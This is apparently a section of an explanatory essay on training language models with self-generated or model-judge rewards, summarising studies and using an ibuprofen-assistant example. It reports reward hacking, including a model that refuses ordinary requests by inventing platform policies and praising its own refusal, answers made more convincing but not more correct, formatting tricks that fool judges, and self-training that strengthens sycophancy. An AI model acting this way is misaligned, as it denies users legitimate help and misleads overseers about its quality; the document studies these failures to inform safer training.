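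The judge improved mostly before the self-training began. Without the 1,630 evaluation examples, its agreement with human rankings was 65.1%. The examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added 3 more. A model had written those examples, but Yuan and colleagues kept only those whose rankings matched human ones. They also used Claude 2, a model outside the loop, to decide when to stop each round of training. This influential example of self-reward therefore still relied on outside evidence. The study included no safety tests, so it doesn't show whether the method would make an assistant more honest or less harmful.

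### Connecting the critic to outside evidence

Newer systems use outside evidence more deliberately. Moonshot AI used checkable tasks to train the critic for Kimi K2, a large open model from 2025. According to Kimi, the model acts as its own critic on tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing a research report. *Kimi K2*, a summary of the technical report, explains that the critic first learns from existing preference data. It then ranks the model's answers by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics, some of them written by people.

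During reinforcement learning, the model also attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Moonshot uses those results to keep training the critic. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describes this as grounding the critic's subjective judgments in objective performance. This is sensible because a critic trained without checkable answers has no way to correct its mistakes. But learning to detect bugs may not help a critic detect a missing kidney warning.

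In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) got their outside evidence from mathematicians because their model writes proofs in ordinary language, which a program can't easily check. The mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. A verifier model learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score.

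The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing the problems it reported. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model to check whether the reported problems were real. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the analyses, as judged by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

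The proof writer initially had a familiar weakness. When it assessed its own proof, it tended to call it correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well as good proofs. Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the writer gives itself, and $m$ the quality of its self-analysis. Provided the output has the right format, the reward is

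$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

A worthless proof scores 0 if the writer rates it perfect, and 0.24 if the writer rates it worthless and accurately explains why. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1, so the writer does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find and label. The developers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the second model to confirm any problems the verifier found. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

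For the hardest problems, the trained model kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed 64 checks or the budget ran out. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The model fully solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and it could usually identify what was wrong with the others. This is strong evidence that a critic can learn to give meaningful passes in fields where experts largely agree on what counts as a mistake. Designers could copy the approach for the ibuprofen assistant by having pharmacists score both the answers and the critic's objections.

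### Errors that become more convincing

When a critic has no outside evidence, its approval can rise while accuracy stays the same. *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, an audit from July 2026, measured this with an answer key withheld from both the model and its judge. The model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics questions from GSM8K, judged its own answers, and was trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

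Accuracy was so low because the experiment suppressed the model's reasoning, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. The gap between the judge's scores and true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the models could reason and were right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in training:

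| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one of three runs, and the strict panel's average over all three was worse, at 65%. Rewarding the model for satisfying the whole panel raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. When the reward came from the answer key instead, the judge's pass rate didn't become inflated.

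The proposed cause is that a judge shown an answer rates how plausible it looks. The audit tested this by changing the judge's instructions. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. The same judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so it had the necessary ability but didn't use it when it started from a given answer.

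If a judge solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. When this kind of judge supplied the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the reward hacking, but the model's accuracy in mathematics didn't improve.

The experiment probably overstates how well this would work in an ordinary loop, because the judge was allowed to reason and the writer wasn't, which made the judge much more capable. On programming problems, writing its own solution before judging reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's errors but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare. For the ibuprofen question, the critic could list the important dangers before seeing the draft,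 but only those it knew about.

Reinforcement learning against a separate judge can have the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on GSM8K with judges that never changed. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results after 150 training steps were:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on new questions | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
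| Qwen judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen judge, 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen judge, 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Correct answers | 61% → 65% | – |

In one accepted solution, the model correctly calculated that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1.

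Larger judges from the same family did less damage, but none of the 12 model-judge pairs Wang tested improved accuracy by more than 4 points. On a larger test set, training on the correct answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 points. A smaller model didn't clearly benefit even from training on correct answers, so the judge can't explain its lack of progress.

### Do reasoning judges solve the problem?

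Wang's judges answered yes or no without working through the problem, so a judge that reasons might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested this on general requests with no answer key. It used scores from 0 to 9 given by a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for true quality. Smaller Qwen judges learned to imitate these scores, either directly or after reasoning, and then provided the reward for training three other models.

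With judges that didn't reason, the scores they gave the models rose to almost 9, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the same answers rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too, but this no longer looked like a success once the researchers read the answers.

One model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, learned to refuse requests. When asked for an essay about personal habits, it claimed that a platform policy banned writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal, and invented a policy that banned the exact request. It used this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected. They rewrote the judge's prompt several times to expose the strategy, but it still fooled the judge, gpt-oss-120b.

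GPT-4.1, which wasn't involved in training, also rated the refusing model highly, giving it 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. An assistant for ibuprofen questions trained this way might refuse every question and still get excellent marks from two unrelated judges.

A conventional test of the judges would not have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet only training with the reasoning judge produced a model that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Giving the larger judge detailed rubrics raised its agreement to 89.7 but didn't prevent the hacking. Liu and colleagues conclude that judges need to be more robust. Their results also show why people need to read some of the outputs in an audit, because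 the model they chose as the outside judge was also fooled.

A judge model can mark wrong answers as correct even when it has been given the right answer. In one of the 16 training runs described in *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026), the model learned to get higher marks from GPT-4o by adding headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers to a set of factual questions correct, although only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Reformatting the untrained model's answers in a similar style, without changing their content, raised its score from 5.3% to 17.3%. Su didn't see the problem again after switching to a much shorter judging prompt, but it had appeared in only one run before that.

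### What self-training strengthens

Self-generated reward seems best at making a model do more reliably what it can already do. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the reward is the log-probability the model gives its own answer, much like the endogenous reward. With the formula given earlier for training under a penalty $\lambda$, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

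$$\pi(y\mid x)^{1+1/\lambda}$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, without teaching the model any new facts. If a model gives a good answer 60% of the time and a bad one 40%, the good answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. If the good answer starts at 40%, its share falls to 31%, 16% and 4%.

Wang found a similar effect in practice. After 50 steps of training with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 23 points when it sampled its answers, but by only 3.5 points under greedy decoding, which could be chance. Training had mostly made its sampled answers more like the ones it was already most likely to give. This gain is useful for an assistant that samples, but further training against a weak judge can undo it.

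Self-training can also strengthen habits that nobody wants. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, started with open models that the researchers had deliberately given one of four faults. They then trained these models on their own outputs. One method had the model revise a draft and learn from the revision, while another had it put a score in front of its answer and learn from both. The table combines these with the study's five other methods, one of which trains on the model's internal activations instead of its outputs:

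| Fault | Runs in which training reduced the fault |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% |

On average, self-refinement raised sycophancy by 7.8 percentage points and self-scoring raised it by 6.0. Training on the model's first answer, with no revision or scoring, left sycophancy almost unchanged but reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs. Reward hacking therefore seems to fall mainly because the model trains on self-generated text, while revision and scoring probably cause much of the rise in sycophancy.

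One study suggests that self-training weakens faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens those that stay the same. The study's sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while its reward-hacking models behaved in many different ways. Using an external reward model produced the same overall result, so replacing the self-critic with another model may not be enough to prevent consistent faults from growing stronger.

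Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions. This suggests that developers should correct a model's known tendency to agree with users before self-training. The self-scoring method was much simpler than Yuan and colleagues' because it didn't compare good answers with bad ones.

In a separate safety test, the faulty models almost never complied with harmful requests before self-training, scoring 0.003 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards the average was 0.113, and the score had risen in 489 of 494 runs. Developers therefore need to repeat their safety tests after self-training, including tests for faults they weren't trying to change.

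For the ibuprofen assistant, the designers could save a copy of the model after each round and have pharmacists rate each copy's first drafts on questions kept out of training. Some of those questions should come from people who are confidently wrong, as in "Ibuprofen is fine with any blood pressure tablet, isn't it?" The designers should choose the copy the pharmacists rate highest, even if the critic scores a later one higher.
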